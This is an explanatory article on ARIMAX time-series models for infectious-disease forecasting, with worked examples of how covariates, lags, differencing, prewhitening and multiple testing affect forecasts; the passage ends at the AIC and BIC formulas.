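# External covariates in ARIMAX models for infectious-disease forecasting: which predictors help and how they are chosen

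## What is an ARIMAX model, and why add outside variables to an epidemic forecast?

An ARIMAX model forecasts a series of measurements, such as weekly influenza case counts, from the series' own past and one or more outside variables, called covariates. ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average, a family of statistical models that use only the past of the series. The X stands for exogenous, meaning that the covariates come from outside the series. Epidemiologists have tried covariates such as temperature and rainfall, vaccination counts, indices of government restrictions, online searches, and case counts from other places. Authors use the name ARIMAX for several equations that handle covariates differently but share the ARIMA core.

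### From engineering to disease surveillance

The ARIMA core of the model descends from signal filters that Norbert Wiener and other electrical engineers developed in the 1930s and 1940s. Nau (2014) recounts in *Introduction to ARIMA models* that the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins later developed a systematic way to apply them to business and economic data. Analysts still follow the cycle set out in their 1970 book: they choose a model form, estimate its coefficients, check whether the leftover errors look like pure noise, and start again if the errors do not.

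To count the deaths that an influenza epidemic adds, a surveillance agency needs a forecast of the deaths to expect without one. Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, describe the standard method, which Robert Serfling published in 1963. It is a regression that fits a straight trend plus sine and cosine waves to weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza. Regressions of this kind ignore the correlation between one week and the next. Choi and Thacker (1981), in *An evaluation of Influenza mortality surveillance, 1962–1979*, proposed that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) replace its regression with a time series forecast. Helfenstein (1986), in *Box‐jenkins modelling of some viral infectious diseases*, applied time series models to viral infections and pointed out that economists used them to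 detect relations between series as well as to forecast. This second use allows a model to include covariates, and Helfenstein (1991) reviewed it for epidemiologists in *The use of transfer function models, intervention analysis and related time series*.

Many more candidate covariates have become available since then. In *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022) list mobility records, online symptom surveys and wastewater samples among the newer sources. They attribute part of the interest in them to forecasting contests such as FluSight, which the CDC began in 2013.

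### How an ARIMA model makes a forecast

Take an invented town that reports 60, 70, 90, 120 and 150 influenza cases in five successive weeks. The simplest autoregressive model predicts each week's count from the count before it:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the count in week t, c and φ are coefficients estimated from past data, and εₜ is the part of the count that the equation cannot predict. Suppose the estimates are c = 20 and φ = 0.8. To forecast week 6, the analyst sets the unknown error to zero and uses the last count, 150, which gives 20 + 0.8 × 150 = 140. The week 7 forecast uses this 140 in place of the unobserved week 6 count, giving 20 + 0.8 × 140 = 132. Later forecasts fall towards 100, the value at which the forecast equals the previous week's count. If the model's past errors had a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval for week 6 is 140 ± 1.96 × 20, or roughly 101 to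 179. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, warns that such intervals tend to be too narrow because the calculation ignores uncertainty about the coefficients and the choice of model.

A moving-average term adds a share of the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If last week's forecast was 20 cases too low and the term's coefficient is 0.5, the model raises this week's forecast by 10 cases, from 140 to 150. Despite its name, the term does not smooth a curve by averaging neighbouring weeks.

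The model implausibly forecasts a fall in the middle of a steep rise because it assumes a fixed level of 100. Differencing removes that level. The analyst models the change from week to week (10, 20, 30, 30) instead of the count, then adds the predicted change to the last observed count. This addition is the "integrated" part of the model's name. If each change is on average half the previous one, the forecast for week 6 is 150 + 0.5 × 30 = 165. With no autoregressive term, a differenced model without a constant repeats the last count, a forecast so simple that any more elaborate model should be more accurate. The aim of differencing is a stationary series, one whose statistical properties do not change over time. Analysts should stop differencing once the series is stationary, because further differencing creates patterns that were not in the data.

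Epidemics grow by multiplication. A rise from 60 to 75 cases and a rise from 120 to 150 are both 25%, though the second adds twice as many cases, and forecast errors usually grow with the counts. Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps and stabilizes the variance. *Evaluation of the trends in the incidence of infectious diseases* (2019), a study of Mongolia's early-warning system, took logs before fitting its models wherever the variance was unstable. Zero has no logarithm, so sparse series with zero-case weeks need some adjustment first.

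Seasonal terms account for patterns that repeat each year. A seasonal difference subtracts last year's count for the same week from this year's, and seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms use counts and errors from a year earlier. The full model is usually written ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)s, where p, d and q are the numbers of autoregressive terms, differences and moving-average terms, P, D and Q are the same numbers for the seasonal part, and s is the number of periods in a year (12 for monthly data and about 52 for weekly). For example, the model selected in *Modelling of Infectious Diseases for Providing Signal of Epidemics* (2011) for measles in Bangladesh was (3,1,0)(0,1,1)₁₂. It has three autoregressive terms, one ordinary and one seasonal difference, and one seasonal moving-average term that uses the error from twelve months earlier.

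### Measuring the errors

A forecast's origin is the date it is made, and its horizon is the number of periods it looks ahead. Forecasters use the training data to choose and estimate the model. The test data are later observations that they use for neither step. In the invented town, the training data end at week 5, and the differenced model stays unchanged, with its coefficient of 0.5. The origin moves forward one week at a time, and the model forecasts the following week each time.

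| Week | Cases | Forecast made one week earlier | Error (cases minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 170 | 165 | 5 |
| 7 | 176 | 180 | −4 |
| 8 | 160 | 179 | −19 |
| 9 | 130 | 152 | −22 |

Studies commonly summarize such errors in three ways. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, which here is (5 + 4 + 19 + 22) / 4 = 12.5 cases. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here 14.9 cases. It is higher than the MAE because squaring gives the two large misses more weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the absolute errors as percentages of each week's count, and here is 8.5%. MAPE allows comparison between a large city and a small one, but it works poorly when counts are low. A forecast of four cases in a week with two has an error of 100%, and a week with none makes the measure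 undefined. All three measures assess only the single number forecast for each week, and forecasters use separate scores for the interval around it.

Once a model is reasonable, adjusting its ARIMA terms brings limited gains. OTexts compares sixteen seasonal ARIMA models on two years of monthly corticosteroid sales in Australia, and the worst model's RMSE is only about 8% higher than the best model's. One series is weak evidence, but it suggests why forecasters look for information outside the series they are forecasting.

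### What a covariate could add

The forecasts in the table turn downwards too late, a weakness that a covariate might correct. Cases in the invented town peaked in week 7, but the forecast made that week was for a further rise, to 179, because counts had only risen so far. The forecasts turned downwards a week later, once the data included the fall. No choice of coefficient can fully fix this, because past case counts show a turn only after it has begun.

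Some outside variables may change before case counts do. Rain fills the pools where mosquitoes breed, and dengue cases follow weeks later. People with a fever may search for remedies before they see a doctor, and the doctor's report takes time to reach the health department. The lag is the delay between a covariate's value and the case count it helps predict. Suppose an index of these searches fell by 10 points in week 7, and in the training data each one-point drop went with 1.5 fewer cases the following week. The forecast for week 8 would drop from 179 to 164, closer to the actual count of 160.

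The lag also limits how far ahead the covariate helps. With a one-week lag, a forecast one week ahead uses the current value of the search index, which the forecaster already has. A forecast four weeks ahead uses the index's value three weeks from now, which the forecaster must also predict.

### Why it may add little

The case series may already contain much of the information a covariate offers. Temperature varies with the time of year, so a model's seasonal terms can capture some of its effect. If warm weeks in March raised dengue in April, the April counts reflect that, and a model that forecasts from those counts includes the effect without temperature data. Trottier, Philippe and Roy (2006), in *Stochastic modeling of empirical time series of childhood infectious diseases data*, studied Canadian counts of pertussis, mumps, measles and rubella from before and after mass vaccination.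 The four diseases differ biologically, yet simple models of the same basic form described them all, with the previous period's incidence and recurring seasonal effects as the main terms. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, likewise point to recent case counts and seasonality as predictors for forecasts weeks or months ahead.

Including a covariate can also make a forecast less accurate, even when the covariate has a real effect. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts: noise that no model can remove, squared bias from a wrong equation, and variance from estimating the equation on a limited sample. Adding a relevant covariate reduces the bias but raises the variance. In ordinary regression, leaving the covariate out adds about β²v to the expected squared error, where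 β is the covariate's true effect and v is the part of its variance that recent counts and the season don't explain. Including it adds about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of weeks in the training data.

In the invented town, σ is 20, there are two years of weekly data, and each degree of temperature truly adds 1.5 cases. Including temperature as a covariate adds 400/104, or about 3.8, to the mean squared forecast error. If temperature departs from what the season and recent counts imply by a standard deviation of only 1 degree, leaving it out adds 1.5² × 1 = 2.25, so the model forecasts better without temperature even though temperature affects cases. If the standard deviation is 3 degrees, leaving it out adds about 20, and including it lowers the RMSE by roughly 2%.

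### Explaining and forecasting

In that last case, the temperature coefficient would be about 2.3 times its standard error, enough to pass the usual significance test. A study of what drives influenza could fairly report an effect of temperature, but a health department deciding how many beds to staff would hardly notice the difference in the forecast.

Health researchers commonly use these models both to predict disease and to explain it. Columbia Public Health's *Box-Jenkins Methodology* names two main uses of ARIMA models in health, which are detecting outbreaks, which depends on a forecast of normal levels, and evaluating interventions after the fact. *Autoregressive Models Applied to Time-Series Data in Veterinary Science* (2020) separates understanding disease from predicting it and focuses on understanding. An explanatory study can use any covariate measured over the same period as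 the cases, but a forecast can use only information available when it is made. Shmueli gives the example of wine, whose quality depends partly on the barrel. Barrel characteristics can help explain the quality of past vintages, but they can't be used in a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a forecast of this week's influenza made a week ago could not have used this week's humidity readings.

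A dengue study by Lauer and colleagues, which they summarize in a later work, shows that the model that best fits past data may not forecast best. They tried 202 models for forecasting the yearly incidence of dengue hemorrhagic fever, a severe form of the disease, in 76 provinces of Thailand, using data from 2000 to 2009. The model that fit those years most closely had 14 covariates. When they left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others, the best model had five. They then tested the five-covariate model and a one-covariate model on data from 2010 to 2014. The one-covariate model forecast better, with about 20% less error than a forecast that repeated each province's ten-year median. Temperature and rainfall had passed an earlier round of selection, but neither was in the final model. The test covered only five years and the models were regressions on annual counts, so the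 result does not establish whether weather data can improve a weekly ARIMAX forecast.

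## How does a covariate enter the equation?

Researchers and programmers use the name ARIMAX for at least four equations, and a coefficient of 10 means something different in each. The statistician Rob Hyndman, who wrote R's forecast package, complained about this in *The ARIMAX model muddle*, a 2010 post on the blog Research tips. One covariate and one autoregressive term are enough to show the differences. As before, yₜ is the number of cases in week t and εₜ is the unpredictable error. The covariate's value in week t is xₜ. If the covariate acts after a delay, the equation uses xₜ₋₁ or xₜ₋₂ instead, and the next section covers how to choose that lag.

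### Inside or outside the autoregression

The most literal way to put an X into ARIMA is to add a term to the autoregressive equation:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + βxₜ + εₜ

This equation is usually called ARMAX, without the I because it involves no differencing. The coefficient β is only the covariate's immediate effect, since each week's count also depends on the previous week's. Suppose φ is 0.6, β is 10, and the covariate rises by one unit for a single week. Cases rise by 10 that week and are still up by 6 the next, because the equation includes 0.6 times the previous count. The increase then shrinks to 3.6, 2.16 and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 extra cases.

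Regression with ARMA errors keeps the covariate out of the autoregression:

yₜ = c + βxₜ + nₜ

nₜ = φnₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here nₜ is the gap between the actual count and the level that the covariate implies, and only this gap carries over from week to week. If the covariate rises by one unit for a single week, cases are 10 higher that week and unchanged afterwards. If the rise is permanent, cases stay 10 higher, whereas in ARMAX the increase grows from 10 to 16 to 19.6 and eventually to 25. Hyndman prefers regression with ARMA errors because β keeps the meaning it has in an ordinary regression.

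With logged counts, both equations describe proportional effects. If β is 0.1, a one-unit rise in the covariate means about 10.5% more cases in the first week. If the rise is permanent, cases in an ARMAX model with φ at 0.6 would eventually increase by about 28%.

The choice of equation depends on whether a covariate's effect lasts. Win Vector's *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle*, a 2024 blog post, illustrates this with a parking lot. Concertgoers park once, but an advertising campaign may attract drivers who return day after day. Covariates can affect disease counts in either way. A public holiday that closes clinics lowers that week's reported cases without preventing any infections, so regression with ARMA errors fits. When humid weather helps mosquitoes spread dengue, other mosquitoes have more infected people to bite, so part of the effect should last, as it does in ARMAX.

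But ARMAX makes the covariate's effect fade at the same rate as every other disturbance. A transfer function model gives it a rate of its own:

yₜ = c + eₜ + nₜ

eₜ = δeₜ₋₁ + ωxₜ

Here eₜ is the covariate's accumulated effect, ω is the immediate effect of a one-unit rise, and δ is the share of the accumulated effect that carries over into the next week. The errors nₜ follow a separate ARMA model. If ω is 10 and δ is 0.3, a one-unit rise lasting one week adds 10 cases, then 3, then 0.9, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14. Setting δ to zero gives regression with ARMA errors, and setting it equal to φ gives ARMAX. The more flexible model has at least one more coefficient, which the analyst must estimate from the same few years of data.

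A simpler way to spread out the effect is to give each of several lags its own coefficient. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *Dynamic regression models*, based on a textbook Hyndman co-wrote, present this as a transfer function too, on the condition that the covariate may influence the outcome but the outcome may not influence the covariate. An index of government restrictions breaks that condition if governments tighten the rules because cases are rising. Its coefficient then mixes the effect of restrictions on cases with the effect of cases on restrictions.

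### Rewriting one equation as the other

Regression with ARMA errors is an ARMAX model with extra covariate lags. Last week's gap was nₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₁ − c − βxₜ₋₁. Putting this into the equation for nₜ, and the result into the equation for yₜ, gives

yₜ = c + βxₜ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − c − βxₜ₋₁) + εₜ

and, after collecting terms,

yₜ = (1 − φ)c + φyₜ₋₁ + βxₜ − φβxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If φ is 0.6 and β is 10, the covariate terms are 10xₜ − 6xₜ₋₁. A one-unit rise in x that lasts one week has no net effect on cases the following week, because the autoregressive term adds 6 cases and the lagged covariate term subtracts 6.

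Each additional autoregressive term adds another covariate lag. MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* gives an example with a covariate coefficient of 0.5 and autoregressive coefficients of 0.8 and −0.4. These three coefficients determine both the autoregression and the covariate terms in the model's ARMAX form, which are 0.5xₜ − 0.4xₜ₋₁ + 0.2xₜ₋₂. As Win Vector points out, an analyst who fits the ARMAX form directly usually cannot impose that link. The analyst therefore estimates five coefficients instead of three.

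Hyndman and MathWorks both see little difference for forecasting between regression with ARMA errors and ARMAX, but this holds only if the ARMAX model includes the covariate lags it needs. *SARIMAX and ARIMA*, part of the documentation for the Python statistics library statsmodels, simulates 5,000 observations from a regression with autoregressive errors, with a true autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 and a true covariate coefficient of 3. Regression with ARMA errors recovered both almost exactly. An ARMAX equation with no lagged covariate estimated the covariate coefficient accurately, at 3.03, but the autoregressive coefficient at 0.18.

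The covariate in this simulation changed at random from one period to the next and caused most of the variation in the series, so the previous value of the series predicted the next one poorly. The theoretical one-step forecast errors of the ARMAX equation are about 50% larger than those of the correct model, even when the forecaster knows the covariate's next value. Adding one lag of the covariate would eliminate this difference. The difference should be smaller for temperature and most other real covariates, because they change little from week to week.

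According to Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Dynamic regression*, the two forms are equivalent if the model has no autoregressive terms, or if the covariate is time or a power of time. Otherwise they fit the data differently, and Hamaker and Mulder suggest choosing between them by fit or by how easy the coefficients are to interpret.

### What differencing does to the covariate

Many epidemic series need differencing before an ARMA model suits them. In a regression with ARIMA errors, the errors nₜ are the part that needs it. Subtracting last week's equation from this week's gives

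Δyₜ = βΔxₜ + Δnₜ

where Δ stands for the change since the previous week. The model differences the covariate along with the cases, and the constant cancels out. The coefficient keeps its meaning: if β is 10 and the temperature rises by 2 degrees, the model adds 20 cases to the predicted change. A seasonal difference works the same way, and it replaces this week's temperature with its departure from the same week last year. A summer exactly as warm as the last one then adds nothing to the forecast.

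Differencing protects against spurious regression, in which two unrelated series appear to move together because both drift. Udny Yule gave an early warning about such "nonsense correlations" in 1926, according to a history of econometrics from Central European University. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold coined the term spurious regression in 1974. Reed College teaches the idea with a regression of attendance at American baseball games on income per person in Botswana. Its p-value, the probability of a relation this strong arising by chance if the test's assumptions hold, is 3 × 10⁻²⁹.

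The assumptions do not hold, because a drifting series stays far above or below its average for long periods. Two such series can easily spend most of a study on the same side of their averages, or on opposite sides. Hundreds of weekly observations may then amount to only a few independent comparisons, though the usual formula treats every week as a separate one. Cumulative vaccinations, for example, only rise, so they will correlate strongly with cases in any year when an epidemic grows or shrinks steadily, whether or not the vaccine works. Correlating week-to-week changes is a stricter test, because the covariate must change when cases do.

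One exception is cointegration, a real long-run relation that keeps two drifting series from moving far apart. *Dynamic regression and “ARIMAX” models*, a set of course notes, lists this among the cases where a regression on the original levels can give useful results. If yₜ − βxₜ is stationary, the errors need no differencing.

The fourth equation that goes by the name ARIMAX differences the cases but not the covariate:

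Δyₜ = βxₜ + nₜ

The covariate now changes the weekly growth in cases instead of their level. If it rises by one unit for one week, cases rise by 10 and stay 10 higher indefinitely. The econometrics program gretl previously fitted this equation. When its developers switched to differencing both series, one of them, Allin, told users there was "nothing inherently wrong" with the old version and that the switch was meant to make gretl compatible with other software.

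Letting a covariate act on Δyₜ can make sense for infectious diseases. If yₜ is the logarithm of cases, Δyₜ is roughly the weekly growth rate, and weather or restrictions that change how easily a disease spreads should affect that rate. The weakness is that the modeled effect never wears off, whereas in a real epidemic the number of people who can still catch the disease eventually falls.

The table shows how many cases a one-unit rise in the covariate, lasting one week, adds under each equation, assuming an immediate effect of 10 cases and φ = 0.6. The last row is for an ARMAX equation in which only the cases are differenced.

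| Equation | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with ARIMA errors | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARMAX | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Transfer function with δ = 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Differenced cases, undifferenced covariate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ARMAX on differenced cases, undifferenced covariate | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 25 |

### Why ordinary least squares misleads

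Fitting an ordinary regression of cases on the covariate, without making these choices, causes problems when the gaps nₜ are correlated over time. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps, and its tests assume that the gaps are independent. In disease data they rarely are, because a week with more cases than the weather implies tends to follow another such week. According to the New Mexico slides, the coefficients are then less precise than they could be, the p-values are usually too small, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is misleading. The AIC scores how well a model fits its training data, with a penalty for each coefficient, and lower scores are better.

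Ordinary least squares understates the variance of the estimated β by an amount that depends on how persistent both the errors and the covariate are. Suppose the errors have an autoregressive coefficient of 0.6 and the covariate has one of 0.8. In a long series, the true variance is about (1 + 0.6 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or 2.8, times the ordinary least squares estimate. A covariate with no effect would then appear significant at the 5% level about 25% of the time. It would also lower the AIC about 40% of the time, compared with 16% if the errors were independent. Among twenty such covariates, several would look useful.

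Regression with ARMA errors avoids this by estimating β and φ together, which approximately minimizes the sum of the squared εₜ. This works only if the ARMA part is adequate, so the analyst should check that no autocorrelation remains in εₜ. Autocorrelation in nₜ is harmless because the model allows for it.

### Which equation the software fits

A function's name does not reliably show which equation it uses. The current help page for R's arima function, R Project's *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series*, describes a linear regression with an ARMA model for the error term. Hyndman's help page for *Arima*, in the March 2026 documentation of the forecast package, gives the same equation. The package's auto.arima function also fits this model and chooses the ARIMA orders automatically, but the user must supply the covariates. In Python, statsmodels also uses regression with seasonal ARIMA errors in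 its SARIMAX function, despite the X in the name.

| Software | Function | Equation with covariates |
|---|---|---|
| R | arima, Arima, auto.arima | Regression with ARIMA errors |
| R, TSA package | arimax | Transfer function, regression with ARIMA errors, or both |
| Python, statsmodels | SARIMAX, ARIMA | Regression with ARIMA errors |
| Python, statsmodels | AutoReg | ARMAX without moving-average terms |
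| MATLAB | regARIMA | Regression with ARIMA errors |
| MATLAB | arima | ARMAX; any differencing applies to the cases only |

Users of the TSA package's arimax function choose how each covariate enters the equation. According to R Project's *Fitting an ARIMA model with Exogeneous Variables*, covariates in xtransf get a transfer function, and those in xreg get an ordinary regression coefficient. A disease study that reports an "ARIMAX model" fitted with auto.arima or SARIMAX has therefore almost certainly used regression with ARIMA errors, even if its methods section gives a different equation.

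Functions also differ in how they handle the constant. In the statsmodels simulation without the covariate, SARIMAX reported a constant of 1.99 and ARIMA reported 9.77 for the same model. ARIMA reports the average level of the series, while SARIMAX reports that level multiplied by 1 − φ. R's arima drops the constant when it differences the series, so a user who wants a steady trend has to use Arima instead and request a drift term.

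Hyndman's 2010 post also warned that R did not difference the data before estimating covariate coefficients and advised users to do it themselves, but that advice is out of date. R Project (2013) announced a change in how arima starts the estimation for differenced models, and the New Mexico slides state that R does the differencing. A user who differences the data by hand and also asks for a differenced model will difference everything twice.

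Some software always differences both series. An analyst who wants the growth-rate equation from such software can supply the covariate's running total, which differencing turns back into the original covariate.

An analyst can quickly check which model unfamiliar software fits by making a forecast, repeating it with the covariate one unit higher in the first week only, and subtracting the first forecast from the second. The differences should match a row of the table of effects, scaled to the estimated coefficients. For example, if they equal β in the first week and zero afterwards, the software has fitted a regression with ARIMA errors.

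### Step and pulse dummies

The same equations can represent sudden events with dummy covariates, which take only the values 0 and 1. A pulse dummy equals 1 only in a single week, such as a week when a storm closed the clinics. A step dummy equals 0 before an event, such as a health ministry widening its case definition, and 1 from then on.

In a regression with ARMA errors, a step dummy with a coefficient of 10 raises the series by 10 cases at once and keeps it there. In ARMAX, the same dummy raises the series gradually. With φ at 0.6, the series eventually settles 25 cases higher, and 95% of that rise happens within six weeks. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, plot the same response for φ at 0.9, where the series needs about 40 periods to settle. ARMAX therefore links how quickly a new policy takes effect to how long ordinary fluctuations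 persist, although the two may be largely unrelated.

A transfer function lets a covariate's effect follow its own pattern over time. The example on the TSA help page models monthly US airline traffic with two terms for a pulse in September 2001. One affects only that month, and the other fades over the following months. An epidemiologist could model a week of panic over an outbreak the same way, with one term for the rush to get tested that week and another for a slower decline in testing.

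Differencing turns a step dummy (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) into a pulse (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). According to Estima's manual for the statistics program RATS, a user who differences only the outcome must therefore enter a lasting shift in level as a pulse. Leaving it as a step would model a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose cases are logged and a lockdown dummy, entered as a step, has a coefficient of −0.1. In a regression with ARIMA errors, the lockdown lowers cases by about 10% for as long as it lasts. In the growth-rate equation, it lowers them by about a further 10% each week, so by the fifth week they are 39% below where they would have been.

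A dummy variable for a single past week does little to help forecast later events. Its coefficient absorbs the unexplained part of that week's count, which amounts to treating the week as missing. This can improve the forecast by keeping one unusual count from distorting the other coefficients. A dummy can predict the effect of a coming event only if the date is known in advance and the training data contain similar events, as they do for public holidays.

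## How are covariates and their lags chosen?

Most disease studies choose covariates and lags using some version of the procedure that Box and Jenkins developed for transfer function models. The analyst lists plausible covariates, fits an ARIMA model to each covariate and to the disease series, and correlates the disease residuals with each covariate's residuals at successive lags. The analyst then adds covariates with significant correlations to the disease model and compares the resulting models by AIC or a similar score.

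### The steps in a study of mumps

Zha, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of meteorological factors on the incidence of mumps*, applied this procedure to monthly mumps incidence in seven regions of mainland China. They built their models on data from 2006 to 2015 and tested them on 2016.

Zha and colleagues considered eight weather variables: average precipitation, days with rain, air pressure, relative humidity, maximum wind speed, and average, minimum and maximum temperature. Mumps spreads through droplets and direct contact, so weather could plausibly affect how long the virus survives outside the body and how much children mix. Symptoms usually appear two to three weeks after infection, so weather that helps the virus spread should raise cases within a month or two, but the researchers examined every lag from 0 to 12 months.

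For each region, the researchers fitted a range of ARIMA models to mumps incidence and chose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is similar to the AIC. They then fitted an ARIMA model to each weather series and used it to filter both that series and the mumps series, a step called prewhitening. The correlations between the two filtered series at successive lags make up the cross-correlation function. At lag 3, for example, it pairs each month's mumps incidence with the weather three months earlier. The table shows the lags at which the correlation fell outside its 95% limits.

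| Region | Significant covariates, with lag in months and sign of the correlation |
|---|---|
| North | Precipitation 5 (+) and 8 (−), air pressure 2 (+), minimum temperature 0 (+) |
| Northeast | Precipitation 6 (−), air pressure 10 (−), maximum wind speed 1 (−), 11 (−) and 12 (+) |
| East | Precipitation 6 (−) |
| Central | Maximum wind speed 10 (+) |
| South | None |
| Southwest | Air pressure 10 (−) and 11 (+), humidity 10 (−), minimum temperature 8 (−), maximum temperature 3 (−) |
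| Northwest | Maximum wind speed 9 (−) |

Zha and colleagues added these covariates to the regional ARIMA models and again used the BIC to choose the final versions. They report that the average error for 2016 fell from 15.57% to 10.87%. The monthly errors they list for the six regions with covariates average 18.6% before the addition and 12.5% after, but the reduction is about 30% either way. The Northeast and the East accounted for two-thirds of the reduction.

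Many of the chosen lags are hard to explain. It isn't obvious how wind could affect mumps ten months later, and in the Southwest the sign for air pressure flips from one month to the next. Zha and colleagues suggest that wind carries the virus further, but more wind went with fewer cases in the Northwest and at two of three lags in the Northeast. If analysts write down the expected sign and lag before looking at the correlations, they can't fit an explanation to every result afterwards.

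### Why prewhitening is necessary

If two series are unrelated and each observation is independent of the last, their correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 100 observations that is 0.10, so any correlation beyond ±0.196 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Disease and weather series are persistent, which widens this spread just as it does for regression coefficients. For two unrelated first-order autoregressive series with coefficients φ₁ and φ₂, Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, give the variance of the correlation in a long series as

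(1/n) × (1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂)

If both autoregressive coefficients are 0.9 and n is 100, the variance of the sample cross-correlation is (1.81/0.19)/100, and the standard deviation is about 0.31. According to a formula from Huang's *Regression with Time Series Errors, Unit Root Test, Spurious Correlation and Prewhitening*, the 5% test then rejects about 53% of the time, even though the two series are unrelated.

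Prewhitening removes the part of each value that the previous value predicts. Suppose temperature follows an autoregressive model with a coefficient of 0.9, and in three successive weeks it is 5.0, 5.5 and 4.2 degrees above average. The filter subtracts 0.9 times the previous value, leaving 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0 for the second week and 4.2 − 4.95 = −0.75 for the third. If cases in those weeks are 50, 60 and 51 above average, the same filter leaves 15 and −3. Both series were above average in all three weeks, but in the third week both were lower than predicted from the second. The analyst correlates the filtered values instead of the original ones.

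Only one of the two filtered series has to be free of autocorrelation. Kushnarev (2025), in *25 Spring 439/639 TSA*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general variance as

(1/n) × (1 + 2Σρₖ(x)ρₖ(y))

where ρₖ(x) and ρₖ(y) are each series' correlations with its own values k periods earlier. If either series has no autocorrelation, every product is zero and the standard deviation returns to 0.10.

The choice of filter still affects the apparent lag. When the analyst applies the covariate's filter to both series, the correlation at each lag is proportional to the covariate's coefficient at that lag. Suppose temperature affects cases only at a lag of two weeks, but the analyst filters the cases with a different model whose coefficient is 0.5. The effect then appears at lags of two, three and four weeks, in the proportions 1, 0.4 and 0.36. The analyst could easily mistake this for an effect that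 builds up over several weeks.

Autocorrelation remaining in the other series causes a similar problem. It makes the correlations at neighboring lags rise and fall together, so one chance result can look like a run of significant lags. *Pathogen-Specific Temporal Coupling Between Outpatient Influenza-like Illness and Hospitalized Severe Acute Respiratory* (2026), a study of Chinese surveillance data, reported no p-values for its cross-correlations because eight of the filtered hospital series were still autocorrelated.

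### When two series share only a season

Two unrelated monthly series can correlate at most lags because both have an annual cycle. If the cycle accounts for half the variance of each and both peak in July, their expected correlation is 0.5 at lag 0, 0.25 at two months, zero at three and −0.5 at six. With ten years of data, the significance limits are about ±0.18, and the expected correlation exceeds them at 11 of the 13 lags from 0 to 12. Any disease that peaks in summer will correlate this way with temperature, ice cream sales and hours of daylight. Huang shows the same effect with American milk production and electricity use, which correlate strongly until the analyst removes trend and season.

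Zhang, Su and Zhong (2022), in *Association between Meteorological Factors and Mumps and Models for Prediction in Chongqing*, describe no prewhitening, and their correlations look much like the effect of shared seasonality. Mumps correlated positively with precipitation at lags of 0 and 9 to 12 months and negatively at lags of 3 to 6 months. All seven weather variables correlated significantly with mumps at some lag.

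A simple autoregressive filter changes the size and timing of an annual wave without removing it, so the analyst should remove the seasonal pattern first. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* (2026) used sine and cosine waves to remove weekly and annual patterns before prewhitening 13 candidate covariates, including drug prescriptions, online searches and air quality. *Assessing the performance of time series prediction models for hemorrhagic fever* (2026), a study of Shaanxi province, subtracted the value from the same month of the previous year and correlated the differences without prewhitening them. This removes a stable seasonal pattern but leaves the persistence from month to month, so the usual significance limits for the correlations may still be too narrow.

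### The cost of many tries

Testing ten covariates at four lags each takes 40 tests. If none of the covariates has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the expected number of false positives is two. Real covariates and their lags are correlated, which lowers the 87% but not the expected number. Studies of online searches can involve far more tests because they can start with thousands of terms.

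The mumps study examined eight variables at 13 lags in seven regions, or 728 correlations. About 36 of these should be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and Zha and colleagues list 17, so the correlations are no evidence that weather affects mumps. The lower errors in 2016 are separate evidence, but they come from a single year.

The simplest correction for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests and 100 observations, a correlation must then exceed about 0.32 instead of 0.20. The stricter threshold also discards useful covariates. A true correlation of 0.25 would pass the ordinary test about 70% of the time but the corrected one only about 22% of the time. Starting with fewer candidates allows a weaker correction that discards fewer useful covariates, which is the main statistical reason for choosing candidates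 on biological grounds.

Researchers can also check whether a covariate is selected again in different data. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time series analysis of mumps and meteorological factors in Beijing, China*, chose temperature in the same month, which had a positive effect. Zha and colleagues found the same for minimum temperature in North China, which includes Beijing, although the two training periods overlap by five years. The studies of Chongqing and the surrounding Southwest agree less well. Both found a negative relation with humidity nine or ten months earlier, but the relation with temperature was positive at a nine-month lag in one and negative at an eight-month lag in the other.

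### Comparing models by AIC and BIC

A covariate that passes the correlation test may still add little to the disease model. Hao and colleagues tried 11 combinations of covariate and lag one at a time, and only two had a significant coefficient and lowered the AIC. These were temperature in the same month and vapor pressure two months earlier. With both in the model, vapor pressure was no longer significant and the AIC was higher than with temperature alone, so they kept only temperature.

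The two usual scores are

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

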